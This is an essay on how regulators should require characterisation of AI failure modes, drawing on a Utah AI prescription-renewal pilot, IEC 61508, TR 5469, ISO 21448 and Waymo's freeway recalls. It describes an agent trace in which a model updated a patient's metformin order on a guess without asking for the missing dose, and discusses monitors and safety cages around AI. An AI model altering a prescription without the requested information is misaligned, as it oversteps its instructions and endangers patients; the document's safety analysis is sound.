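# What regulators should require as adequate characterisation of AI failure modes

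## Failure modes, hazards and what it means to characterise them

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system, or one part of it, stops doing what it should. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives as examples a valve that does not open, an engine that does not start and a software timer that runs out too early. Human actions count too, including omitted steps. In many industries, safety law requires makers to know how their products can fail before selling them, and to show a regulator what they know. Characterisation is the documented account they give the regulator of which failure modes exist, what triggers them, how often they occur and what harm follows. Engineers have long written such accounts for valves, but they have much less experience with software that plans and carries out its own work, and nobody has settled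 what would make an account of its failures adequate.

The demand for characterisation usually starts with a legal duty in general words. Article 9 of the EU AI Act, for instance, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk, but leaves most of the method open. Technical standards, written by committees of engineers and other specialists, supply the method. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but once the Official Journal of the EU cites a harmonised standard, a maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the product meets the duty. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an independent body checks the evidence before the product reaches the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act's requirements are fixed, while most of the standards meant to spell them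 out were still working drafts early in 2026. Regulators also take definitions from standards, including those of "hazard" and "foreseeable misuse" according to ANSI, the American standards body, so a loose definition in a standard can make a legal duty unclear.

### From failure to harm

Most of the vocabulary is in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The example of an electric kettle shows how the terms connect.

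| Term | Meaning | In the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A distinct way in which a system or part stops doing what it should | The switch does not cut the power when the water boils |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Boiling water and steam |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | The kettle boils on while a child reaches for the handle |
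| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment | A scald |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely a scald is, and how bad |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after control measures are in place | What remains once the maker has added a second cut-out |

The chain from hazard to harm can break at several points, so the guide bases the probability of harm on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs (the kettle tips over), and whether the person can avoid or limit the harm.

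A hazard can exist without a failure. A kettle that works perfectly can scald someone, while one that never heats up has failed without endangering anyone. A maker who lists only the ways parts break will therefore miss some of the harm. Definitions also differ on what counts as one failure mode. *Failure Mode*, a U.S. Department of Energy glossary entry, gives the example of a pump that fails to run, and counts a seized shaft and a faulty circuit breaker as two different modes. Under the IEC's definition, "does not run" could be the mode, and the shaft and the breaker its causes. The difference hardly matters for a pump, but the list for a system that can send a wrong prescription for fifty different reasons could have one entry or fifty, depending on the definition.

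Wrong information, such as a wrong number on a screen, injures nobody directly. The Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide for medical device makers, treats it as a link in a chain of causes that can end in a hazard. Language models mostly produce information, so most of their failures come early in such chains, and how much harm they lead to depends on what happens next.

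ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a draft guide to machine learning in such devices, notes that general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition suits business planning. Health care and the EU AI Act instead define risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Under the business definition, a firm could keep a thorough risk register that covers lost customers and bad publicity but omits injured patients.

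According to the guide, the public misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. What counts as safe therefore depends heavily on who looked for hazards and how thoroughly they looked.

### Four questions

An adequate characterisation has to establish whether the list of failure modes is complete enough, what triggers each one, how often each occurs and how bad the result is.

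Risk combines frequency and severity, and regulators have the most practice with these two. Both depend on the other two answers. A triggering condition is whatever in a situation sets off the hazardous behaviour, and unless it is known, a frequency measured in one place is hard to apply in another. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a part that wears out on a test bench, but a fault that comes from design or training recurs whenever its conditions do, so its frequency depends on how often users create those conditions. If long medication lists trigger a fault, a clinic with many elderly patients on ten medicines each may see it as often in a week as another clinic does in a year.

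Completeness is the hardest to judge, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Let *f* be how often a failure mode occurs per thousand uses, and *s* the average harm when it does. The expected harm per thousand uses is then

*H* = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ + *U*

where *U* is the contribution of every failure mode missing from the list. More precise measurement of the listed modes makes the first part of the sum more certain and leaves *U* where it was. (Multiplying is only one way to combine the two ingredients. Many regulators prefer a grid of categories, since a thousand rashes do not obviously add up to one death.)

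What goes into *U* depends on what people know. Known failures are those that someone has already seen, in this product or in one like it. Foreseeable failures are those that no one has yet seen here but that a competent team would expect from the design, from similar products and from the way people behave. *Safety aspects* counts misuse as foreseeable when it results from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A third group consists of failures that nobody has thought of. The maker does not have to analyse these in advance under the EU AI Act, because the duty covers risks that are "known and reasonably foreseeable".

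### An agent that renews prescriptions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to text with text. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model plans steps and acts through tools, with few human approvals. Nannini and colleagues list five traits of an agent: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without asking about each one, changes things in the world beyond the conversation, and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider tool use the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

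A clinic might use an AI agent to renew prescriptions. When a patient writes through the clinic's website that she is nearly out of tablets, the agent reads the message in the inbox, searches her health record, writes an order into it and sends the order to her pharmacy. It can also look up what pharmacies have dispensed to her, run a drug-interaction checker and pass the case to a clinician. Its users are the patients, the clinicians who take the cases it passes on, the pharmacists who receive its orders and the staff who set its rules.

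The agent could harm patients in at least three ways. It could renew an old dose that a specialist has since lowered, so the patient takes too much. It could renew apixaban, a blood thinner, for someone who has started taking ibuprofen, and the combination could cause a serious bleed. Refusal shouldn't be treated as the safe default either, because if the agent turns down or loses a request for apixaban, the patient could run out and have a stroke caused by a clot.

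Doctronic has run such a system in Utah since January 2026, in a trial for which the state waives certain rules. The system covers 192 drugs, including both apixaban and ibuprofen, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current prescription. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it is sent, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients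 after it is sent. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement also requires an effective plan to "monitor and minimize both identified and unknown risks". That goes further than the EU phrase. The requirement makes sense only for measures that work without anyone knowing what the failure will be, such as a short list of drugs, a limit on refills, or a physician's review before the order is sent.

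On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent the state a letter of concern. They wanted the programme halted because of side effects and drug interactions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The trials still grew, and by October Utah had four AI pilots in medicine (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

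The figures so far fall far short of a characterisation. About three months in, a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated every reported disagreement between the system and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" or below, although an outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures, drawing on reporting by the Utah radio station KUER. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

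The rate is more than 2% if the physicians reviewed fewer than 600 renewals, and about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317. Either rate would measure only frequency. A regulator would still need to know what triggered each of the 13 cases and whether they were instances of one failure mode or 13 different ones. The company's headline result is 97% agreement with human doctors, but if the reviewer sees only what the system saw, the two can agree and both be wrong.

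### Emergent failures, and failures nobody looked for

To find out why an agent failed, engineers start with its trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results on one task. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) prints a trace from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, working on a request to update a patient's medication order. The agent first submitted an update without reading any document or specifying which one to change, and the tool returned an error because the document number was missing. The agent then listed the patient's files, found two orders for the diabetes drug metformin, one for 500 mg twice a day and a later one for 1,000 mg, and chose to update the later one, even though the request didn't give the new dose. After further safety training, the same model asked the user for the missing information.

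A current model may well not make this mistake, but the example is still instructive because a compulsory field in a form stopped the first attempt. If the tool had filled in the latest order by default, the model would have behaved the same way and the tool would have worked as its designers intended, yet the agent could have altered a patient's prescription on a guess. This is an emergent failure, meaning one that arises from interaction between model, tools, people or other agents and that no part shows when tested alone.

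An agent's memory can also cause failures, even when the notes it keeps on past cases are true. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, includes an agent that treats an earlier change of medication as a reusable rule, one that remembers a drug worked before and does not check what the patient takes now, and one that repeats old advice to someone who has since become pregnant. These scenarios are illustrative and do not show how often such failures occur in any real clinic. But they are published, so a company that now sells a renewal agent with a memory would struggle to call such failures unforeseeable.

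A failure can be emergent and still foreseeable, because "emergent" describes where a failure comes from, not what anyone could have known beforehand. People often treat "emergent" as if it meant "unforeseeable", which favours the maker, since a failure that nobody could have predicted sounds like bad luck. It is fairer to ask what methods, data and reports of similar incidents were available at the time, and what the maker did with them.

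Some drugs on Utah's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Doctronic's protocol does have the system ask patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient can forget, or not know what the result meant. If the researchers are right about what the system has access to, a renewal that ignores a bad blood test would be foreseeable, because anyone could find the gap by comparing the list of drugs with the list of data the system reads.

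In harder cases, whether a failure was foreseen depends on how specifically it is described. It is easy to predict that an agent will some day misread an abbreviation in a patient's record, but not which abbreviation or in whose record. Almost every failure is foreseen if the description is as broad as "sends the wrong dose", but with enough detail almost none are. A workable description would let an investigator recognise the same failure if it happened again.

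*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes agents that plan correctly but then issue the wrong call to a health-record system, and it notes that small changes in wording or format can trigger this error. To reconstruct such an event, an investigator needs a record of which data the agent read, which tools it called and with what values, and who approved the result. The survey finds that systems built from many tools and services often keep no such record from end to end. Doctronic has committed to logging every decision point, and its monthly reports to the state include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases.

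## Industrial safety systems: IEC 61508 and failures counted in advance

Industrial plants face the strictest demand for characterisation. Before a chemical plant starts up, engineers have to list the ways each part of its safety equipment can fail and calculate how often those failures will happen. They follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The IEC published the current edition in 2010, and several industries have their own versions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) includes decision-support tools among the standard's possible uses when wrong results from those tools may affect safety. That description would fit a clinic's prescription agent, although medical devices have separate standards.

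IEC 61508 covers safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, to protect against a particular dangerous event. Suppose a compressor fills a tank with gas. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts off the gas if the pressure is too high. These three parts form a safety system with a single function, and engineers count the failures of that system. They need to know much less about the compressor, because the system guards against high pressure whatever compressor fault causes it.

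### Random and systematic failures

When a valve spring weakens with age and breaks, the failure is random. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will break, but among thousands in service a fairly steady number break each year. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the instructions, and it goes away only when someone changes them. If an engineer writes the wrong pressure limit into the specification, every tank built to it will overfill in the same way, and a new sensor won't help. Rausand's university lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, class ageing and stress as causes of random failure, and errors in design or in people's interaction with the equipment as causes of systematic failure.

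IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate the probability of failure from random faults and keep it below a maximum. For systematic faults, they must use methods that help to avoid them (*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, 2024).

### Counting hardware failures

The usual tool for hardware is a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers take one part at a time, list its failure modes, work out how each mode affects the safety function, and look up its rate in records from similar parts. In an extended version described by Rausand, they also estimate what share of the failures the system's built-in diagnostics will detect. The table shows this analysis for the tank, with invented figures. A dangerous failure leaves the system unable to act, while a safe one shuts off the gas when there is no need to.

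| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Failures per billion hours | Share detected | Dangerous and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reading sticks at a normal value | Dangerous: nobody notices high pressure | 400 | 60% | 160 |
| Sensor | Reading jumps to maximum | Safe: needless shutdown | 300 | – | – |
| Controller | Output freezes | Dangerous: valve gets no command | 100 | 90% | 10 |
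| Valve | Sticks open | Dangerous: gas keeps flowing | 500 | 0% | 500 |
| Valve | Closes by itself | Safe: needless shutdown | 800 | – | – |

If the system shuts off the gas whenever its diagnostics find a fault, only the failures in the last column count. They add up to 670 per billion hours, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about one every 170 years. The sticking valve accounts for three quarters of the total, so the engineers know to spend money there, perhaps on a device that moves the valve slightly every week to check that it isn't stuck.

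IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with these targets:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
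| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The hourly rate applies to functions that work continuously or have to act more than once a year. According to course material from the Norwegian university NTNU, an accident follows almost immediately when a continuous function fails. For functions that rarely have to act, engineers use the last column instead. If staff test the tank's system once a year, a hidden fault lasts half a year on average before they find it. The chance that the system is broken when the pressure rises is then about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380 hours, or 1 in 340. The calculated rate falls within SIL 2 by either measure.

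A good failure rate is not enough, because the standard also sets requirements for the safe failure fraction, which is the share of a part's failures that are either safe or detected. For the sensor it is (300 + 240) / 700, or 77%. Without a backup, a simple part with that figure can serve in a SIL 2 function, but a complex one only in SIL 1. A part counts as simple only if engineers know all its failure modes and how it behaves in each. A modern pressure sensor contains a microprocessor, so it would probably count as complex, and the designer would have to install a second sensor to claim SIL 2. In effect, the standard sets stricter requirements for a part when the list of its failure modes may be incomplete.

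The calculation rests on strong assumptions. Each part must have only a few failure modes, and enough similar parts must have been used under similar conditions to give a believable failure rate. Engineers also have to find any shared cause, such as a power cut, that could disable several parts at once. Hardly any manufacturer could confirm the calculated total by observing finished systems, since that would take centuries of operation.

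### Why software gets no failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same faults, so records from a thousand installations don't give a failure rate the way records from a thousand valves do. IEC 61508 therefore judges software by how rigorously its developers worked.

iTeh's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft software part of the next edition of IEC 61508, requires developers to write down the safety requirements, design the architecture, test each module, test the modules together and then validate the whole. A compulsory annex guides their choice of techniques. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of standards, the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the safety integrity level (SIL) that a function needs and the "systematic capability"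 that its software has achieved. It also adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change, and moves the analysis of software failures earlier, to the design of the architecture.

All this is indirect evidence, because a careful team can still make a mistake. It is reasonable evidence for ordinary software, since a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks that code. For the tank, the requirement might be "close the valve above 8 bar". The code would have a line that does this, and a tester could simulate 8.1 bar and see whether the valve closes.

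### Why a trained model fits neither track

Chips that run AI can fail at random like any others, and engineers can calculate how often. But an FMEA needs components that each do a recognisable job, and a trained language model has none to list. It consists of billions of numbers, none of which has a failure mode like a valve's "sticks open".

The software track doesn't fit either, because in machine learning the choice of training data largely replaces the specification. ISO and IEC explained this in a January 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). No document sets out what a clinic's agent should do with every message a patient might write, so a reviewer has no complete specification to compare the agent with.

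A reviewer also can't read the design. In ordinary software, engineers usually keep the measures against different risks separate, so they can check each one alone. In a trained model, according to TR 5469, extra training data for one risk can affect the measures against others. If developers train the agent on more examples of patients who take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, its handling of aspirin may change too, and they would have to test everything again. Tests of trained models are also weaker. Testers of ordinary software work from both the description of the problem and the structure of the code, which roughly match, but the structure of most trained models doesn't match the description of the problem.

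TR 5469 suggests an indirect approach in which developers identify the hazards, then check that their data cover each one in enough variety and that results stay stable when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. This would restore some of the rigour of the software track. But a company that builds an agent on another firm's language model usually cannot inspect the training data. It can apply these checks to its own test cases, which is useful but covers only half of the method.

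### Classes of AI, and two unfinished standards

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

| Class | What engineers can do with it | Use in a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| I | Develop and review it under existing standards | Existing standards apply |
| II | Meet part of the existing standards, and fill the gap with additional methods | Possible with additional requirements |
| III | Neither of these | No adequate method known as of January 2024 |

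It also grades how the AI is used. At level A the AI works inside the safety system, and at level B it only helps engineers develop that system. At level C it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D the AI is isolated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function, and any class is acceptable.

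TR 5469 says deep learning models will probably fall in class II or III. It doesn't classify language models specifically, but a language model that decides by itself whether to renew a prescription looks like class III, because nobody has a set of methods that would show its decisions to be safe enough. Its memory could be a further obstacle, because the classification allows learning during use only at level D, and an agent that carries notes from one patient's case to the next is arguably learning during use.

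ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report, so it only gives guidance. Nemko Digital, a certification company, notes in its summary, *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, that products cannot be certified to the report and that the report does not match AI systems to safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO and IEC are now preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, as the Serbian standards institute, ISS, recorded in *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

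The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), and publication is expected in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a page from The 61508 Association, an industry group. The draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, covers class I software, but covers class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the new edition is published before TS 22440, makers of class II systems will have a standard that depends on requirements they cannot yet use. For class III, the draft scope covers only the hardware that runs the software.

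### Putting a simple limit around the AI

TR 5469 offers a way to use AI whose failure modes nobody can characterise. It favours an architecture that stays safe when the AI fails over one that relies only on making the AI better. In one version, called a safety cage, a non-AI safety function calculates an acceptable range for each output and blocks anything outside it. In another, a monitor detects problems and switches to a simple backup controller or turns the equipment off.

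*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes a separate monitoring function as a popular safety measure, and *AI at work* (2021) notes that earlier guidance on AI in machines relied on classic safety functions such as light barriers. A light barrier stops a robot arm when someone steps through the beam, whether the robot's neural network misclassified a hand as a box, received a bad update or failed in a way nobody anticipated.

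A big advantage of limiting the consequences of failure is that it also reduces the harm from failure modes missing from the maker's list. The limiter is simple enough to be assessed fully under IEC 61508, with an FMEA for its hardware and a readable specification for its software. The regulator can then ask for hard evidence about the limiter and much less evidence about the AI.

But the limiter needs a quantity that shows when harm is near, a way to measure it without relying on the AI, and a safe state to fall back on. The tank has all three, but the clinic's agent has them only in part.

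Doses come closest. A short program could reject any apixaban order above the maximum daily dose, which would stop a tenfold error. It would not catch a renewal at the old dose for the patient whose specialist has lowered it, because the old dose is normal for other people. A stricter program could require every renewal to match the latest dose in her record, but then the agent would have nothing to decide about doses. TR 5469 warns that tight limits make the AI behave like the limiter and remove the benefit of using AI. For doses that loss seems acceptable, since the clinic gains little from a language model's judgement there.

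Drug interactions are harder, even though a table of dangerous combinations is easy to check and would include apixaban with ibuprofen. People can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so the clinic may learn about it only from a sentence in the patient's message, which the agent reads. If the agent overlooks that sentence, the interaction checker receives an incomplete list and approves the order. By Rausand's definition, two layers of protection are independent only if no common cause can defeat both, and here a single misreading defeats both. The clinic could fix much of this by asking patients to tick their painkillers on a form that goes straight to the checker.

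The safe state is also a problem, because refusing apixaban can lead to a stroke, whereas closing the tank's valve is safe. Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only as long as something keeps controlling it, and a patient on long-term medication is in a similar position. A simple timer could send a clinician every request left unanswered for two days, and another rule could send every refusal. Both rules are easy to verify, but they work only if clinicians have time for the extra cases.

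The approach fails for free text. Suppose a patient asks whether she should stop her blood thinner before a dental appointment, and the agent gives bad advice. Its reply consists of ordinary words, and no measurable quantity has crossed a limit. The clinic could restrict the agent to approved replies, but it would then lose much of the reason for using a language model.

A second language model could check the replies. TR 5469 allows monitors that use AI if the maker justifies how independent they are, but two models trained on much of the same text may share misconceptions. A clinician could check the replies instead, but TR 5469 cautions that human oversight sometimes reduces risk too little and can add new risks. It gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car because he doesn't know there is black ice on the road. A clinician might likewise overrule a sensible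 refusal without having seen what the agent found in the record.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measurements that could support a functional-safety analysis of agents. They include how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation before certain steps and whether people can interrupt it. Confirmation and interruption are limits in the sense of TR 5469, and an engineer can test whether they work. The rate of unsafe actions resembles a SIL target but is much less informative, because it depends on which tasks the testers chose. For example, an agent can score well on a hundred routine prescription renewals and still fail on a patient with an unusual history.

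A regulator could still use the architectural approach for part of the job. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the automotive version of IEC 61508, recommended different safety requirements for functions that engineers can specify and those they cannot. For an agent, the maker could list every action it can take and state which independent check limits the harm from each. "Send an order" would have several checks, but "Write to the patient" might have none. The maker would then have to produce evidence about the model itself or stop the agent from taking that action.

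## Road vehicles: ISO 21448 and hazards nobody has listed yet

A self-driving car can cause an accident even when every part works as its engineers intended. An automatic emergency brake might misclassify a road sign as a car ahead and brake hard on a motorway. Nothing has broken, so an FMEA of the hardware would not reveal the problem. ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, would not help either, because it deals with faults and assumes that a function is safe if it works as specified.

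ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call ISO 21448, covers cases where that assumption is wrong. It also includes a procedure for hazardous scenarios nobody has identified yet, so it matters for any system whose list of failure modes is likely to have gaps.

### Working as designed, and still unsafe

The standard defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. If the specification omits an uncommon road sign, the car cannot handle that sign. If a camera sees only 100 metres ahead, the car may notice an obstacle too late. Either weakness can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition activates it. In the braking example from ISO (2022), the insufficiency is poor object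 recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

This vocabulary suits the clinic's prescription agent much better than the terms used for valves and springs. If the agent overlooks a sentence about ibuprofen, its performance is insufficient, and the triggering condition might be that the patient mentioned the painkiller in passing at the end of a long message. If it renews levothyroxine without access to blood tests, the specification is insufficient.

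The analysis also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway function in town may directly cause the hazardous behaviour, while one who falls asleep doesn't cause it but can no longer correct it. A physician who approves an agent's renewals without reading them is in much the same position as the sleeping driver.

An ISO 26262 analysis can miss such hazards even when someone looks for them. Each hazard is rated by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can keep control, and hazards with low ratings need only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the AI wrongly decides that a road is suitable, the driver may let go when it is unsafe.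 This hazard needed only quality management under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible for steering, but it required an assessment of the residual risk under ISO 21448, since it could cause severe injuries. A company could likewise rate a prescription agent as low-risk because a physician is formally responsible, and regulators should be wary of that argument.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts every scenario that a vehicle could meet into four areas:

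| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car passes a clean stop sign in daylight | Low sun blinds the camera as the car approaches a stop sign |
| **Unknown** | Something odd that nobody foresaw, and that the car handles well | Something that nobody foresaw, and that the car handles dangerously |

The maker has to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazardous scenario, it can improve the system, restrict when or where the function works, or hand control to the driver. If low sun blinds the camera, the maker could add radar or disable the function at dawn and dusk.

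Engineers cannot fix unknown hazardous scenarios individually until they find them, and the standard provides several ways to do so. One is to analyse possible triggering conditions on paper. Engineers go through the sensors, planning algorithms, brakes and steering, and the ways people might misuse the system, and ask what could expose a weakness in each. This works well for problems an experienced team can imagine.

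Developers use exploratory testing to look for triggering conditions that nobody has listed yet. Test drivers cover long distances on public roads, and engineers simulate combinations of conditions that rarely occur together. Suppose the first 100,000 miles turn up ten new triggering conditions, the next 100,000 four, and the next 100,000 only one. The decline would be a good sign, but it could also mean that the cars kept driving the same streets.

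The maker also has to set an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the limit on risk, for example one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The validation target is the evidence needed to show that the limit is met, for example an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that makers can base the criterion on several principles. One requires the new system to be at least as safe as what it replaces. Another, positive risk balance, requires it to prevent more harm than it adds. A third requires the maker to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

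### What clause 11 requires

Clause 11 deals with the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. The maker has to produce validation results for these scenarios and an evaluation of the remaining risk. Nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of, but the maker can run the system for a long time under realistic conditions and count hazardous behaviour whatever its cause. This gives some evidence about *U*, the harm from failure modes missing from the maker's list.

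Evidence from test drives covers only the conditions in which the cars drove, and the run has to be very long before it can support a claim about rare failures. When a test run reveals a hazardous scenario and engineers change the software, the miles driven by the old version are no longer full evidence about the new one.

The search for hazardous scenarios has to continue after vehicles are sold. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, in which manufacturers monitor incidents in the field and resolve the problems they find. The clause implies that some hazardous scenarios will first appear on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part in a test.

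### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop sign in fog

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies this approach to the AI inside the vehicle. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

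Its main addition is a chain of documents linking the safety of the whole vehicle to the training data. Developers must trace each requirement for the AI to a vehicle-level requirement or to a known weakness. They must also analyse how gaps in the data could make the AI unsafe, and tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle about any conditions in which the AI performs inadequately.

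Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through an example for BSI, in which a model finds traffic signs in camera images. The evidence for stop signs looks like this:

| Level | What the developers write down |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | How many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles |
| Sign detection | Finds the sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, and places it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
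| Model | Scores at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and accuracy of position |
| Conditions | Reaches that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and with partly hidden or damaged signs |
| Data | Includes every viable combination of those conditions |
| Independent test | Reaches the score on images from people who did not develop the model, up to a haze setting of 0.5 |

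This is far more than most makers of language-model agents could offer. A reviewer can see why the model needs a score of 0.90, where the developers looked for weaknesses, and at what level of haze the model stops being good enough. The engineers can use the haze limit to decide when the car should slow down or stop, but someone first has to work out what a haze setting of 0.5 means in metres of visibility.

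But a reviewer should still ask how the misses are spread across signs. If developers pool the frames from many signs, 95% could mean that the model misses every sign in one frame out of twenty, which is harmless because it can detect the sign in the other frames, or that it never detects one sign in twenty, which could kill someone. The data requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. The listed conditions combine in 1,728 ways, and the data set has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take more than 74,000 images. The set has about 52,000. Some combinations are presumably impossible, and the developers added synthetic images where real ones were scarce, but whether the set meets the requirement depends largely on which combinations count as "viable".

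The pictures also came from German roads, although the car is for Britain, so the developers removed signs that British roads don't have. These checks all cover conditions that someone thought to list. The list includes damaged signs, for example, but not a stop sign held by a road worker.

### Waymo's average, and the closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and has the best-known safety record in the industry, and few AI products have evidence as good. Its analysis of driverless driving through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes over 271 million miles. Those figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where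 human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), Waymo wrote that the system had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began installing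 new software on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later.

Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 10 November, one of its cars briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways the next day. The department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the corrective measures that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide and issued two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. It had already fixed the software for the recall concerning police hand signals. At the end of November, the only remedy for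 the closed-lane problem was to stay off freeways.

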